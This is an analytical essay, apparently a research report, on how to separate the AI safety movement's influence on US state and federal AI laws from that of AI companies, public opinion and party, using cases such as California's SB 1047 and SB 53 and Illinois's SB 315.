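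The licensing debate also shows that ties can be poor predictors of policy positions. OpenAI and Anthropic were both linked to Open Philanthropy. OpenAI's Sam Altman favoured licensing, but Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners".

The network's reach did not guarantee results either. The following year Politico reported, in *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, that a loose campaign led by IBM and Meta was winning the argument in Congress. Representative Ted Lieu, who had once called himself "freaked out" by advanced AI, now wanted to know exactly what harm a law would prevent. The safety network may still have had influence. The companies may have organised because they thought it had a lot, and Congress might have lost interest in frontier models even sooner without it.

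### Shared lobbyists and changing jobs

The Washington Examiner reported that by 2025 Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republican congressional offices and six with Democratic ones. One of the Republican hosts, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana, introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025. The bill would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the best AI chips. Many effective altruists support limits on chip exports to China, and the newspaper presented the bill as a possible sign of their influence. Banks's office did not respond when asked whether the fellow had worked on it.

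The article also includes the rival explanation that national security hawks want the same limits for their own reasons. A senator with those views would not need a fellow to propose such a bill, but would have good reason to want one who understood chips. Horizon replied that host organisations entirely direct the fellows' work, and a person close to it told the newspaper that some fellows are sceptical of both export controls and effective altruism.

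In the states, the ties are between advocacy groups. Encode AI and the Secure AI Project hired the same Nebraska firm within days of each other. They apparently shared a firm in Tennessee too, where they jointly run a campaign called Tennesseans for AI Safety. The Secure AI Project's policy director and its leader, Nick Beckstead, both used to work at Open Philanthropy. The Washington Examiner treats the shared firms as a sign of coordination. A shared firm alone is weak evidence, because a few firms may represent many clients in a small state capital, but the close dates, the joint campaign and the common bill make coordination much more likely here. Coordination doesn't show that either group influenced a legislator, however, and it makes each group a less reliable source on the other's success.

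Individual careers connect the companies, the funders and the government more directly. Jason Matheny founded CSET, worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, became chief executive of RAND, and in 2023 joined the trust that helps oversee Anthropic. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left for Anthropic in 2025.

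The direction and date of these moves matter, even though the moves look alike on a map. Christiano could have brought ideas from the safety movement into the institute. Kelly's move could not have brought Anthropic's views into decisions she had already made, unless the prospect of such a job affected them, and nothing public suggests that it did. Matheny at least made a claim about policy, telling a RAND meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and a forthcoming executive action. He was judging his own organization's work and had a reason to impress his staff, though he was also well placed to know.

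### Agreement or influence?

Officials who already worry about AI risk are more likely to want a fellow who knows about it. A tie between an office and the movement may therefore result from agreement rather than cause it. The Secure AI Project describes the same process when it mentions "inbound interest" from elected officials, meaning that the officials approach the group.

An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that 20 of 100 congressional offices are worried about AI risk, and that 40% of worried offices introduce an AI safety bill, compared with 5% of the rest. Ten of the worried offices take a fellow, and so do 4 of the other 80. Suppose also that the fellows have no effect at all. Then

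offices with a fellow: (10 × 0.40 + 4 × 0.05) / 14 = 30%

offices without: (10 × 0.40 + 76 × 0.05) / 86 = 9%

Offices with a fellow are more than three times as likely to introduce a bill, even though the fellows changed nothing. More detailed maps would not help, because they would not show what each office would have done without its fellow.

Short of assigning fellows at random, the best approach is to follow offices over time. Suppose that offices with fellows went from 2 AI proposals a year before the fellow arrived to 5 afterwards, while similar offices without fellows went from 1 to 3. The estimated effect is

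(5 − 2) − (3 − 1) = 1 proposal a year

The subtraction removes the hosts' greater initial interest in AI and the general rise in attention to it. It does not account for offices that had already decided to take up AI and then looked for a fellow to help. A researcher can check for this by looking at whether the hosts' activity was rising before the fellow arrived, as the revolving-door economists did with lobbyists' revenue before the senator left. Offices that wanted a fellow but lost them to another office would make a better comparison, since they had shown the same interest.

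Departures are informative too. If a fellow leaves on a date fixed a year earlier and the office's work on AI then stops, the fellow was probably driving it. But offices tend to keep the fellows they value most, so the departures a researcher can observe may be those of the fellows who mattered least. The Senate Commerce Committee, for example, hired its Horizon fellow full-time.

Any technical fellow makes it easier for an understaffed office to write an AI bill, whatever the fellow believes, so a researcher could compare offices with Horizon fellows to offices with TechCongress fellows. If both groups did more on AI, but only the Horizon offices turned towards catastrophic risk, the difference would point to the fellows' outlook and not just the extra help. The researcher would still have to allow for offices choosing a programme because of its fellows' outlook.

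Small numbers limit all these designs. With 15 congressional placements, and a 1 in 10 chance that an office introduces an AI safety bill in a given year, one would expect one or two bills even if the fellows had no influence. If the fellows doubled the rate, there would be about three. But three or more would occur by chance 18% of the time, so even a doubling would be hard to detect. Counting smaller actions, such as hearing questions, letters and amendments, would give researchers more data. Dated drafts from a few offices would also help, because they could show whether a fellow proposed the language on catastrophic risk or was only asked to edit it.

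## How can the movement's effect be told apart from that of AI companies?

A dated draft can show that an advocate proposed a clause, but not that the advocate was necessary for its adoption, because an AI company may have wanted the same thing. This problem has grown as companies have come to support frontier AI laws. The Secure AI Project, Anthropic and OpenAI all backed SB 315, the 2026 Illinois law that requires independent audits. Under preference attainment, all three get the same credit for its passage, though the bill might have passed without any one of them.

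### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle described alliances of this kind in a 1983 article, "Bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists in the American South supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought the sales were wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained from the bans because their legal competitors could not sell that day. A legislator could please both groups while mentioning only the Baptists' reasons.

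Firms in such an alliance often care most about the form of a rule. In 1977, for example, Congress in effect required new coal-fired power stations to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmental groups wanted cleaner air, but producers of high-sulphur coal wanted scrubbers in particular, because power stations could otherwise have cut pollution by switching to a rival's low-sulphur coal.

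Frontier AI laws fit the theory only partly. Their main duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million, which include Anthropic and OpenAI, and not to smaller firms. A company that wanted to keep newcomers out would be unlikely to choose such a law. It could still gain if the law constrained its large rivals, because a company that already pays for a safety programme benefits when its competitors have to pay too. In its letter supporting SB 53, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) reprinted, Anthropic praised the bill for "creating a level playing field".

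*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar account from a former congressional staffer, who thought large companies might want to turn their existing practices into law to force competitors up to the same level. But only three of the study's 17 interviews touched on companies using AI policy to affect competition. One interviewee dismissed the idea in early 2024 because AI developers had yet to commercialise their products successfully. By May 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. Another interviewee gave a reason that remains more plausible, arguing that when training a model costs a billion dollars, regulation adds little to the barriers that small firms already face.

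Companies can also profit from a law without hurting any rival. According to MultiState, OpenAI has argued for what it calls "reverse federalism", in which matching state laws add up to a national standard. One set of rules is cheaper to follow than many different ones.

The theory also assumes that the moralists and the profiteers are different people. Anthropic, founded largely out of concern about safety, may be both, and on most clauses the two motives would lead it to the same position.

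### Anthropic's requests in California

In July 2024 Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it would support SB 1047 if the legislature made 15 changes. The bill's author, Senator Wiener, amended it in August. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, describes the amendments. The table tracks the six requests that Anthropic treated as major, and two minor ones (on incident reports and contractors) that were not met in 2024 but were met in SB 53.

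| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 after the August amendments | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No penalties before harm, except over safety plans, false statements or imminent danger | Fines only for harm or imminent danger, but the state could still seek a court order earlier | Fines for failing to publish, report, be truthful or follow one's own plan |
| Abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division | Abolished, with some powers moved to an existing agency | No new regulator |
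| Drop uniform pricing for computing and AI models | Dropped | None |
| Drop identity checks on buyers of large amounts of computing | Kept | None |
| Protect only whistleblowers who report breaches of a safety plan or false statements about it | Broader protection kept | Also covers reports of catastrophic danger |
| Consider the quality of a company's plan when judging its liability for a catastrophe | Added | No liability clause |
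| Allow 15 days for incident reports instead of 72 hours | 72 hours kept | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk |
| Remove whistleblower rules for contractors | Kept in a simpler form | Removed |

In a second letter in August, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It told Governor Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, but did not ask him to sign it.

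Zeff (2024), in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, quoted Wiener as saying that the amendments addressed "the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry". Wiener thus gave Anthropic some of the credit, but his mention of "many others" makes its influence hard to separate from that of other companies. Calvin attributed the end of uniform pricing to feedback from start-ups and larger companies. Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* traced several changes to Anthropic's suggestions, but also described months of resistance from Google and Amazon.

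The clause on the quality of safety plans is the best evidence of Anthropic's own influence, because Anthropic asked for an addition, while most opponents wanted less in the bill or no bill at all. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener in early August that the bill would hinder innovation and investment, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for a veto in its *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), a week after the amendments.

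### Where the other companies stood

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Google's and Meta's positions on later laws are harder to establish because companies often leave public opposition to trade associations. TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed SB 53 unless the legislature amended it further, while the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it outright.

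Company positions on New York's RAISE Act are the least clear. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, attributes the removal of an audit requirement during the negotiations to "heavy industry influence" but does not name a company. OpenAI later cited its work with New York lawmakers as evidence that it supports safety rules. Yet its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund the network that campaigned against Alex Bores, one of the act's authors. A researcher coding company positions would have to decide whether to count a president's political spending as part of the company's position.

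In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic began on opposite sides. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, reported in April that OpenAI was backing SB 3444. The bill would have shielded developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused over $1 billion in property damage, if they had published a safety plan and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and backed SB 3261, which combined safety plans and incident reports with liability for harm to children.

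Both companies then supported SB 315. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that TechNet objected to the bill's audits because no national standards existed for them. NetChoice, two other trade groups and the American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, also opposed the bill. A study that treats the industry as one actor would miss that part of it won in Illinois and part of it lost.

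Some employees also disagree with their companies. In June 2024, a group of current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter warning that AI companies had financial reasons to avoid oversight. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted it at the start of one of its analyses of SB 1047. That September, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Newsom to sign the bill. Some were staff of companies that opposed it. Researchers should count these employees on the side they supported, not on their employer's. But their letters were influential partly because they had worked inside the companies, so researchers shouldn't attribute that influence to the advocacy groups alone.

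### Comparing agreed and disputed clauses

The main remedy is to separate the clauses on which advocates and an allied company agree from those on which they differ. Suppose that both have taken a position on 20 clauses. They agree on 12, and the legislature adopts their shared position on 9 of these. They want opposite things on the other 8, and the advocates win 2. (These numbers are invented.)

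| | Clauses | Advocates got their way | Company got its way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 12 | 9 (75%) | 9 (75%) |
| Disputed | 8 | 2 (25%) | 6 (75%) |
| All | 20 | 11 (55%) | 15 (75%) |

The split shows that the advocates usually lost when the company opposed them, so their overall success rate of 55% is a poor guide to what they could win against it. If the company's agreement made no difference, a gap at least this large in the company's favour would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The real uncertainty is greater, because legislators trade clauses in the same bill against one another.

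The company won 75% of the time with or without the advocates on its side, but the advocates may still have helped it. On disputed clauses, the company would usually be asking for a weaker duty or none, and defenders of existing policy tend to win anyway. On the 12 agreed clauses, both were asking for something new, and the company might have won far fewer of them on its own.

The agreed clauses cannot settle this. Suppose that none of the 9 would have passed without support from at least one of the two. Each row below would then produce exactly the same record:

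| What it took to pass the 9 clauses | Would pass without advocates | Would pass without company | Advocates' influence | Company's influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates were necessary and sufficient | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Company was necessary and sufficient | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Both were necessary | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Either was sufficient | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

If the movement and AI companies were both necessary, their separate influences add up to 18 clauses, although only 9 passed. If either was sufficient on its own, neither is credited with any influence, as could happen with the opponents of the 2025 moratorium. Only their combined influence, 9 clauses, is the same in every row.

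The disputed clauses don't identify the right row either, because they show how advocates fare when the company opposes them, not when it stays out. Clauses on which the company took no position would be more useful. If advocates won half of those, they could evidently win some things without its help. But companies may stay silent mainly on clauses that affect them little, and those are probably easier to pass.

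### The comparison on real clauses

Anthropic's letter allows a rough version of this comparison. Anthropic and the sponsors of SB 1047 agreed on three principles: companies should publish safety plans, be truthful about them, and bear some liability if a poor plan led to a catastrophe. SB 53 included the first two. Anthropic wanted to weaken or remove seven provisions in the table, which is every item except the request on plan quality. SB 53 was closer to Anthropic's position on six of the seven and closer to the sponsors' on the scope of whistleblowing.

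The alliance won two clauses out of three, while the advocates won one dispute out of seven. This matches the pattern in the invented example, but it overstates Anthropic's success, since two of the seven disputes were included only because Anthropic eventually won them. Without those two, the advocates won one out of five. The sponsors may also have stopped wanting some of the provisions by 2025. Above all, nearly every opponent of SB 1047 wanted less regulation, so the advocates' six losses don't count as wins for Anthropic in particular.

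Liability is the most informative clause, since Anthropic's interest and the advocates' concern for safety could easily have diverged there. In 2024 Anthropic had proposed that developers share liability even when someone else used their model to cause a disaster. Both allies accepted the principle, but SB 53 does not include it. Neither seems to have pressed hard for liability in 2025, since Anthropic's letter of support leaves it out and the Secure AI Project's letter does not list it among the features it defends. Its absence from the bill therefore may not show that the alliance was weak against the rest of the industry and the governor.

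### Who asked first, and who wrote the text?

Timing can rule out some claims of influence. Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, supported SB 315 only after the legislature had passed it, as Transformer noted, so its support cannot have helped the bill pass. Anthropic's letter of support for SB 53 mentions confidential summaries of the risks from internal models, a provision that legislators added in the September amendments, so Anthropic probably wrote the letter after most of the cuts to the bill. The endorsement may have helped persuade Newsom to sign, but any influence Anthropic had on the earlier text must have come through private contacts, such as its technical assistance to Wiener.

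An early request is better evidence of influence if it is also unusual. Anthropic asked for a 15-day reporting deadline a year before SB 53 included one. New York and Illinois kept 72 hours, so California had other options. But the EU AI Act also sets a general limit of 15 days for reporting serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems. Wiener's staff could have taken the number from Anthropic, the EU or somebody else.

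A bill's drafts would show where a clause came from. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project helped shape Illinois's SB 315, and the group had also backed SB 53 and the RAISE Act. If the audit clause was already in SB 315 before OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bill, the companies probably didn't originate it. Their support could still have been necessary to the bill's passage, by reassuring legislators who would not vote for a law that every AI company opposed, but the drafts wouldn't show this clearly.

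### How companies influence AI policy

Researchers need an account of what companies do before they can know which private contacts to look for. Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in January and February 2024, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Most worked in American government, research or civil society, and a few were in Britain or the EU. The team showed the experts a list of ways that industry can influence policy, then asked which mattered most in AI and whether any were missing. The final list has 15 mechanisms. The table shows the number of interviews in which experts identified each mechanism as important, where the paper gives that number.

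| Type | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Personal engagement | Advocacy (13 of 17 interviews); obstructing procedures (1) |
| Incentives | Donations and gifts (4); private threats (0); the revolving door |
| Information | Setting the agenda (15); withholding or selecting information (9); flooding officials with information (1) |
| Culture | Shared identity; personal relationships; status (7) |
| Indirect influence | Through academics (10); through private regulators such as auditors; through public relations; through the media |

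Wei and colleagues studied regulatory capture, which they define as industry influence that produces a policy against the public interest. Most interviewees did not think US AI policy had been captured in this sense. They mainly feared weak rules or none, rather than strict rules that protect established firms, the danger Yandle describes.

The counts measure attributed influence, with the usual weaknesses. Nobody in the sample worked for a company that develops general-purpose models, and showing interviewees a list encourages them to recognise what is on it. The interviews also took place before any American state had passed a frontier AI law. Still, the low count for donations is a reason not to concentrate on campaign money, at least for that period.

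Comparing clauses would miss some of these mechanisms. Interviewees worried that companies set the agenda by publishing voluntary safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which legislators then treat as the natural starting point. If so, the clause a company influenced most may be one that everyone agrees on. Companies could also support an audit law and later influence the auditors. Safety advocates use several of the same methods, including funding researchers and building relationships with officials, so evidence that one of these methods was used does not show who was responsible for a clause.

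### Who is changing whom?

Anthropic's $40 million gift to Public First Action, the nonprofit arm of the Public First network, makes attribution even harder. Gage reports that Dario Amodei and Anthropic researchers also gave to the network's campaign committees. Suppose a $10 million campaign wins a clause, and Anthropic paid $8 million of that. Anthropic's money made no difference if other donors would have replaced it. Otherwise, the clause depended on both the company and the campaigners, and it would be wrong to credit the movement alone.

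Anthropic's gift does not show that it controls Public First's positions, because donors often look for people who already agree with them. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that companies may support academics because the academics' sincere commitments "happen to line up" with the companies' own. A better test would be to follow Public First's positions on subjects where its interests differ from Anthropic's. If Public First had opposed federal override of state laws and then endorsed an override bill that Anthropic had written, that would be evidence of Anthropic's influence.

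One can reasonably argue that companies are using the movement. Advocates raise public concern about catastrophe, and the resulting laws largely require what Anthropic says it and many other developers already do. SB 53 looks more like Anthropic's 2024 proposal than the bill advocates sponsored that year. But the governor's veto of that bill explains the difference between the two bills at least as well, since it gave the sponsors their own reason to ask for less.

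The movement may also have influenced the companies. Anthropic's safety policy drew on the work of ARC Evals, a nonprofit safety group now called METR, so an idea that seems to have passed from a company into law came partly from the movement. OpenAI also appears to have moved toward the movement's position. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024, backed a liability shield in early 2026, and supported mandatory audits a few weeks later. However, legal experts had told Munis that the shield was unlikely to pass, so OpenAI may have switched to a bill that could. According to *Illinois lawmakers just passed America's strongest AI safety bill* (2026), from the automated news digest ClawdBytes, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that the shield had never reflected the company's real position and that backing the whole bill was an oversight. That is hard to reconcile with the company's position in April, when a spokesperson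 defended the bill's approach to Wired.

Anthropic's support for the Illinois audits is also weaker evidence of a change of mind than it seems. In August 2024 it worried that SB 1047's auditors would have to judge whether a company had taken "reasonable care", under binding rules from a state agency. The Illinois auditors check only whether a company follows its own safety plan. Anthropic could have held the same view throughout while the audits changed to suit it. Wisor wants the next law to require outside evaluation of the risks themselves and of whether a model is ready for release. If Anthropic or OpenAI endorsed such a law before it was likely to pass, that would be much stronger evidence that advocates had changed the company's position.

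## How can the movement's effect be told apart from that of public opinion?

Legislators may pass an AI law because voters want one, whatever advocates and companies do. The Secure AI Project itself attributed legislators' interest in its bills to public support for AI rules. If that is right, public opinion rather than advocacy explains much of the movement's success. To find out how much, a researcher has to measure what the public wanted as well as what the groups wanted.

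### The public, the affluent and interest groups

The best-known attempt to do this, Gilens and Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), covers American federal policy. It used 1,779 questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002. Each question asked whether people favoured a specific policy change, and Gilens and Page recorded whether the change happened within four years.

They estimated support at the middle of the income distribution, to represent average citizens, and at the 90th percentile, to represent economic elites. The second group is a rough stand-in for the rich, since its household income was only about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. For interest groups, they recorded the positions of 43 prominent organisations and industries, and combined them into an index:

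alignment = ln(*F* + 1) − ln(*O* + 1)

*F* is the number of groups strongly in favour of a change, plus half the number somewhat in favour. *O* is the same for opponents. Because the index uses logarithms, the first group to support a change adds 0.69 to it and the eleventh adds only 0.09. Gilens and Page assumed these diminishing returns, so their results are not evidence that the first few groups on an issue matter most.

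The table shows how strongly each set of preferences predicted policy change, first alone and then with the other two held constant. All three predictors run from 0 to 1.

| | Coefficient alone | Coefficient with the others |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | .64 | .03 |
| Economic elites | .81 | .76 |
| Interest groups | .59 | .56 |

Each estimate here is for one of three groups (affluent citizens, average citizens or interest groups), with the other two held at neutral. A change had an 18% chance of adoption when 20% of affluent citizens favoured it, and a 45% chance when 80% did. The chance was 16% when five interest groups strongly opposed a change and none favoured it, and 47% when groups were strongly favourable. It stayed near 30% whatever average citizens wanted. Business groups had a larger combined effect than mass-membership groups (.43 against .24), mainly because about twice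 as many of them took part in each issue.

Average citizens still often got what they wanted, because they often agreed with the affluent. Gilens and Page called this "democracy by coincidence". Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, later defended the distinction between a group's influence and the match between its preferences and policy. This is the same as the distinction between influence and preference attainment.

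Adding public opinion to the model hardly reduced the coefficient for interest groups, because the groups' positions had almost no correlation with those of average citizens (.04). Public opinion therefore could not have made the groups look influential. But most Americans share the AI safety movement's general worry about AI. If the movement won when the public agreed with it, those victories would not show whether the legislature was following the movement or the public.

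### How well the findings hold up

Average citizens and the affluent agreed so often that it is difficult to separate their effects on policy. Their preferences correlated at .94 in the raw data and .78 after Gilens and Page corrected for survey errors that the two groups shared. Bashir (2015) simulated data in which average citizens had a substantial coefficient of about .4, and reported that Gilens and Page's method estimated it to be near zero in more than 20% of trials.

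Gilens replied that correlated predictors make estimates less precise but do not bias them, and that the original estimates were precise enough to tell the two groups apart. He also found that Bashir had shrunk the effect while constructing the data, then discarded about 95% of the simulated datasets, keeping an unusual set. Without those two steps, the method gave a near-zero result less than 1% of the time. This answers the simulation well but does not remove the problem. *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns 2026) shows that the results depend on the size of the correction for shared survey errors, which nobody can know exactly.

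Bashir also found 185 cases in which the middle and the affluent disagreed, and the middle got its way in 47% of them. This undercuts the popular claim that the rich always win, but it is weaker evidence that the middle had influence, because in these cases the middle was more likely to favour existing policy, which usually survives.

A further objection is that all three predictors together explained only 7.4% of the variation in outcomes. Gilens and Page had acknowledged this in their original article, where they suggested that better measures of the wealthy and of interest groups might explain more, but that other causes or chance might account for the rest.

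Enns concludes that researchers cannot tell from the data which income group policymakers follow, and instead analyses the public as a whole. In that model, public opinion and interest groups had effects of similar size (2.95 and 2.66, on a different scale from the table above). In the blog post *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated…”?*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) asked Enns whether this changes the political conclusion much, since the rich still seem to have more influence. Enns agreed that influence probably rises steeply among the very rich, but the surveys do not cover them. The most important result for research on advocacy is that interest groups predict policy in both analyses, while the finding that ordinary citizens have no influence has not held up.

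### Why group positions predict policy when money hardly does

Baumgartner's team found that the richer side was hardly more likely to win, which seems to contradict the idea that interest groups have an effect. The Sunlight Foundation argues that the two studies looked at different groups. Gilens and Page counted only the most powerful lobbies, which can afford to lobby everywhere at once, while Baumgartner's team included many smaller organisations whose efforts cancelled out. Membership of the top tier is stable. Of the 100 businesses and business associations that spent the most on lobbying in 2011, 91% were still in the top 100 in 2012.

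The two results are also closer than they sound. On its own, the alignment of interest groups explained 2.8% of the variation in policy outcomes, a correlation of about .17. Baumgartner's team found a correlation of .08 for a side's resources, and sampling error could easily account for the difference. Both studies therefore fit a weak relationship, and the teams differed in whether they emphasised its existence or its weakness.

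The two studies show little about small groups such as Encode or the Secure AI Project, which would not have appeared on a list of the country's 43 most prominent lobbies. The survey questions also covered proposals prominent enough for a national poll, and pollsters seldom ask about a single clause of a bill.

### When the public agrees with a group

*Affluence, congruence, and lobbying success in EU climate policy* (De Bruycker and Colli, 2023) uses EU opinion polls to compare 157 groups active on six issues by how many citizens shared their position. On air quality standards, for example, 58% of citizens agreed with Friends of the Earth Europe and 28% with the farm lobby Copa-Cogeca.

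A group with 40% of the public on its side had a 34% chance of getting its preferred outcome, and a group with 60% had an 85% chance. Lobbying budgets mattered less. Groups that spent more than €1 million a year on lobbying had an 87% chance, compared with 71% for those that spent up to €100,000. The extra money helped only when between 40% and 72% of citizens agreed with the group. Above that range, poorer groups were already likely to win, so public agreement could make up for a lack of resources.

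These percentages are less precise than they look. De Bruycker and Colli counted supporters of stricter rules as successful if the EU passed any relevant binding law, and it did so on five of the six issues. The analysis includes 109 groups with clear positions but only six policy outcomes, so one different decision could have changed the results substantially. A group that weakened a law before it passed would also count as having lost.

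Groups succeeded more often when the public agreed with them, but experts did not rate those groups as more influential. This is De Bruycker and Colli's most useful finding for separating success from influence. They infer that policymakers were responding to the public, and that public agreement is mostly a "passive" resource, which groups benefit from but don't control. In the terms of preference attainment research, the popular groups had more luck. But the experts may have overlooked groups that helped to make a position popular years earlier.

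### Two roles for opinion

Public opinion can be a confounder. If worried voters elect legislators who want AI rules, and safety groups then choose to work in those legislators' states, opinion causes both the advocacy and the laws. A researcher who ignores opinion will then give the groups too much credit.

A movement can also influence policy through public opinion. If a group's campaign worries voters and legislators respond by passing a law, the campaign has caused the law, even if the group never met a legislator.

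The same records can fit both accounts. Imagine 200 states of similar size, half with a safety campaign and half without:

| Opinion when the legislature votes | Bills passed with a campaign | Bills passed without a campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 48 of 80 (60%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Unfavourable | 4 of 20 (20%) | 6 of 60 (10%) |
| All | 52 of 100 (52%) | 26 of 100 (26%) |

The states with a campaign passed 26 percentage points more bills. Among states with the same opinion, the gap is 10 points. If the groups went to states where opinion was already favourable, controlling for opinion is right, and the campaigns' effect is 10 points. If the campaigns raised the number of favourable states from 40 to 80, their effect is the full 26 points. Controlling for opinion would then understate their effect by 16 points, because it leaves out the influence they had by changing opinion.

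No statistical test on this table can decide between the two, so a researcher needs to know which came first. The best control is therefore public opinion before a campaign began, which the campaign cannot have caused. Opinion measured when the legislature votes is a bad control if the campaign may have changed it.

Even a study that starts from an early measure of public opinion can miss the influence of campaigns that came before that measure. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a pause, so a study that used 2024 polls as its starting point would miss any effect the letter had already had.

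Advocates can also use public opinion without changing it. In Utah, Encode commissioned a poll and used it in text messages to voters. If such a poll shows legislators that their voters favour a bill, the group has changed what legislators believe about opinion. Campaigns that influence legislators this way would work better where the public already agreed. De Bruycker and Colli similarly argue that groups with money can "activate" public support, although their statistical evidence is weak.

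### What Americans think about AI

Polls show widespread concern about AI. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties. Only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. Our World in Data compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) and found this pattern in all five. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll covered there, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

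These figures make it plausible that legislators would have wanted to act on AI even without the movement, but they do not show which policies legislators would have chosen. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might want independent audits, a ban on chatbots for children, a tax on data centres or a complete halt.

State legislators agreed less about AI policy as survey questions became more specific. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, reports answers from 129 legislators in 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022. Almost all (96%) supported careful management of AI, and 65% thought it better to start regulating now than to wait, but only 45% would support a law requiring companies to carry out risk assessments for certain AI products. The response rate was about 2%, and the levels are out of date because the survey predates the frontier AI laws. The size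 of the drop is still a good reason not to use general worry as a measure of support for audits.

General worry about AI also cannot explain why similar laws differ. California's legislature added an audit requirement to SB 53 and removed it within two months, and public opinion is unlikely to have reversed in that time. Of the three states' final laws, only Illinois's requires audits. Researchers have to explain such differences by looking at the people who negotiated the bills, or at how opinion on audits differed between the states.

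The details of a law may therefore be the best place to look for the movement's own influence. Few voters have a view on whether a company should report an incident within 72 hours or 15 days, or whether contractors should count as whistleblowers. If a safety group wins such a detail, public opinion is less likely to explain it than to explain the passage of the whole law. However, a company or an official may also have wanted that detail.

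Concern about an issue also differs from its salience, which here means how much it matters to voters when they choose a candidate. A person can tell a pollster that AI threatens humanity and then vote on the cost of living. The 2026 elections gave little sign that AI decided many votes, because Republicans lost close races whichever AI camp supported them. Pollsters could measure salience better by asking voters to name their most important issues without a list, or to choose between candidates who differ on AI and on other subjects. Legislators might still act on a concern that few people vote on, if they expect it to grow or if no voters oppose them.

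### What else makes people worry?

The movement would have a claim to influence through opinion if it had made people more worried about AI, but it has many rivals as an explanation. Each should leave a different pattern in the polls:

| Possible cause | Where worry should rise most |
|---|---|
| Data centres | Near new and planned sites, especially if electricity bills go up |
| Jobs | Among workers whose tasks AI can do, and young people looking for work |
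| Child safety | Among parents, after news about children and chatbots |
| AI incidents | Across the country, soon after the event |
| Safety campaigns | Among people the campaigns reached, who mention catastrophe or loss of control |

A poll that asks only whether AI is moving too fast groups together people who think so for different reasons. Asking for their reasons would help, though people may repeat ones they have recently heard. Surveying the same people repeatedly would be better, because a researcher could see whether people reached by a campaign changed their minds more than similar people who weren't.

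The causes can also work together. An AI incident may get much more attention if a safety group explains it to journalists. Neither would then have moved opinion as far alone. Research reviewed by De Bruycker and Colli suggests that individual groups have little power over public opinion, so it would be surprising if a few small organisations had produced most of the concern in these polls. They may have had more effect on which risks people connect with AI and which remedies legislators consider.

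### Why party matters too

California, New York and Illinois all had Democratic legislatures and governors when they passed their frontier AI laws. Party is another confounder if Democrats are more willing to regulate AI and safety groups put more effort into states that Democrats control. In Jacobson and colleagues' survey, 67% of Democratic legislators preferred formal government regulation of AI to looser oversight, compared with 38% of Republicans.

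The parties began closer together than this suggests. Jacobson and colleagues studied AI laws that states passed between 2019 and 2022 and identified four things that could trigger a partisan split: how supporters defined the problem, which policy tool they chose, who took part, and which existing policy area the bill seemed to belong to. In 2019, Idaho legislators considered a bill on software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. The bill's supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased. After that argument met resistance, they dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias and focused on opening it to public inspection. The Republican-controlled legislature passed the bill unanimously.

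In Colorado, a 2021 bill on discrimination in insurance pricing set insurers and chambers of commerce against civil rights and consumer groups, and passed on a party-line vote. A 2022 bill on facial recognition won some Republican votes. All six academics who gave evidence supported it, and it covered schools as well as the police, which made the debate look less like an ordinary dispute about crime. Jacobson and colleagues call choosing a policy area in this way "subsystem shopping".

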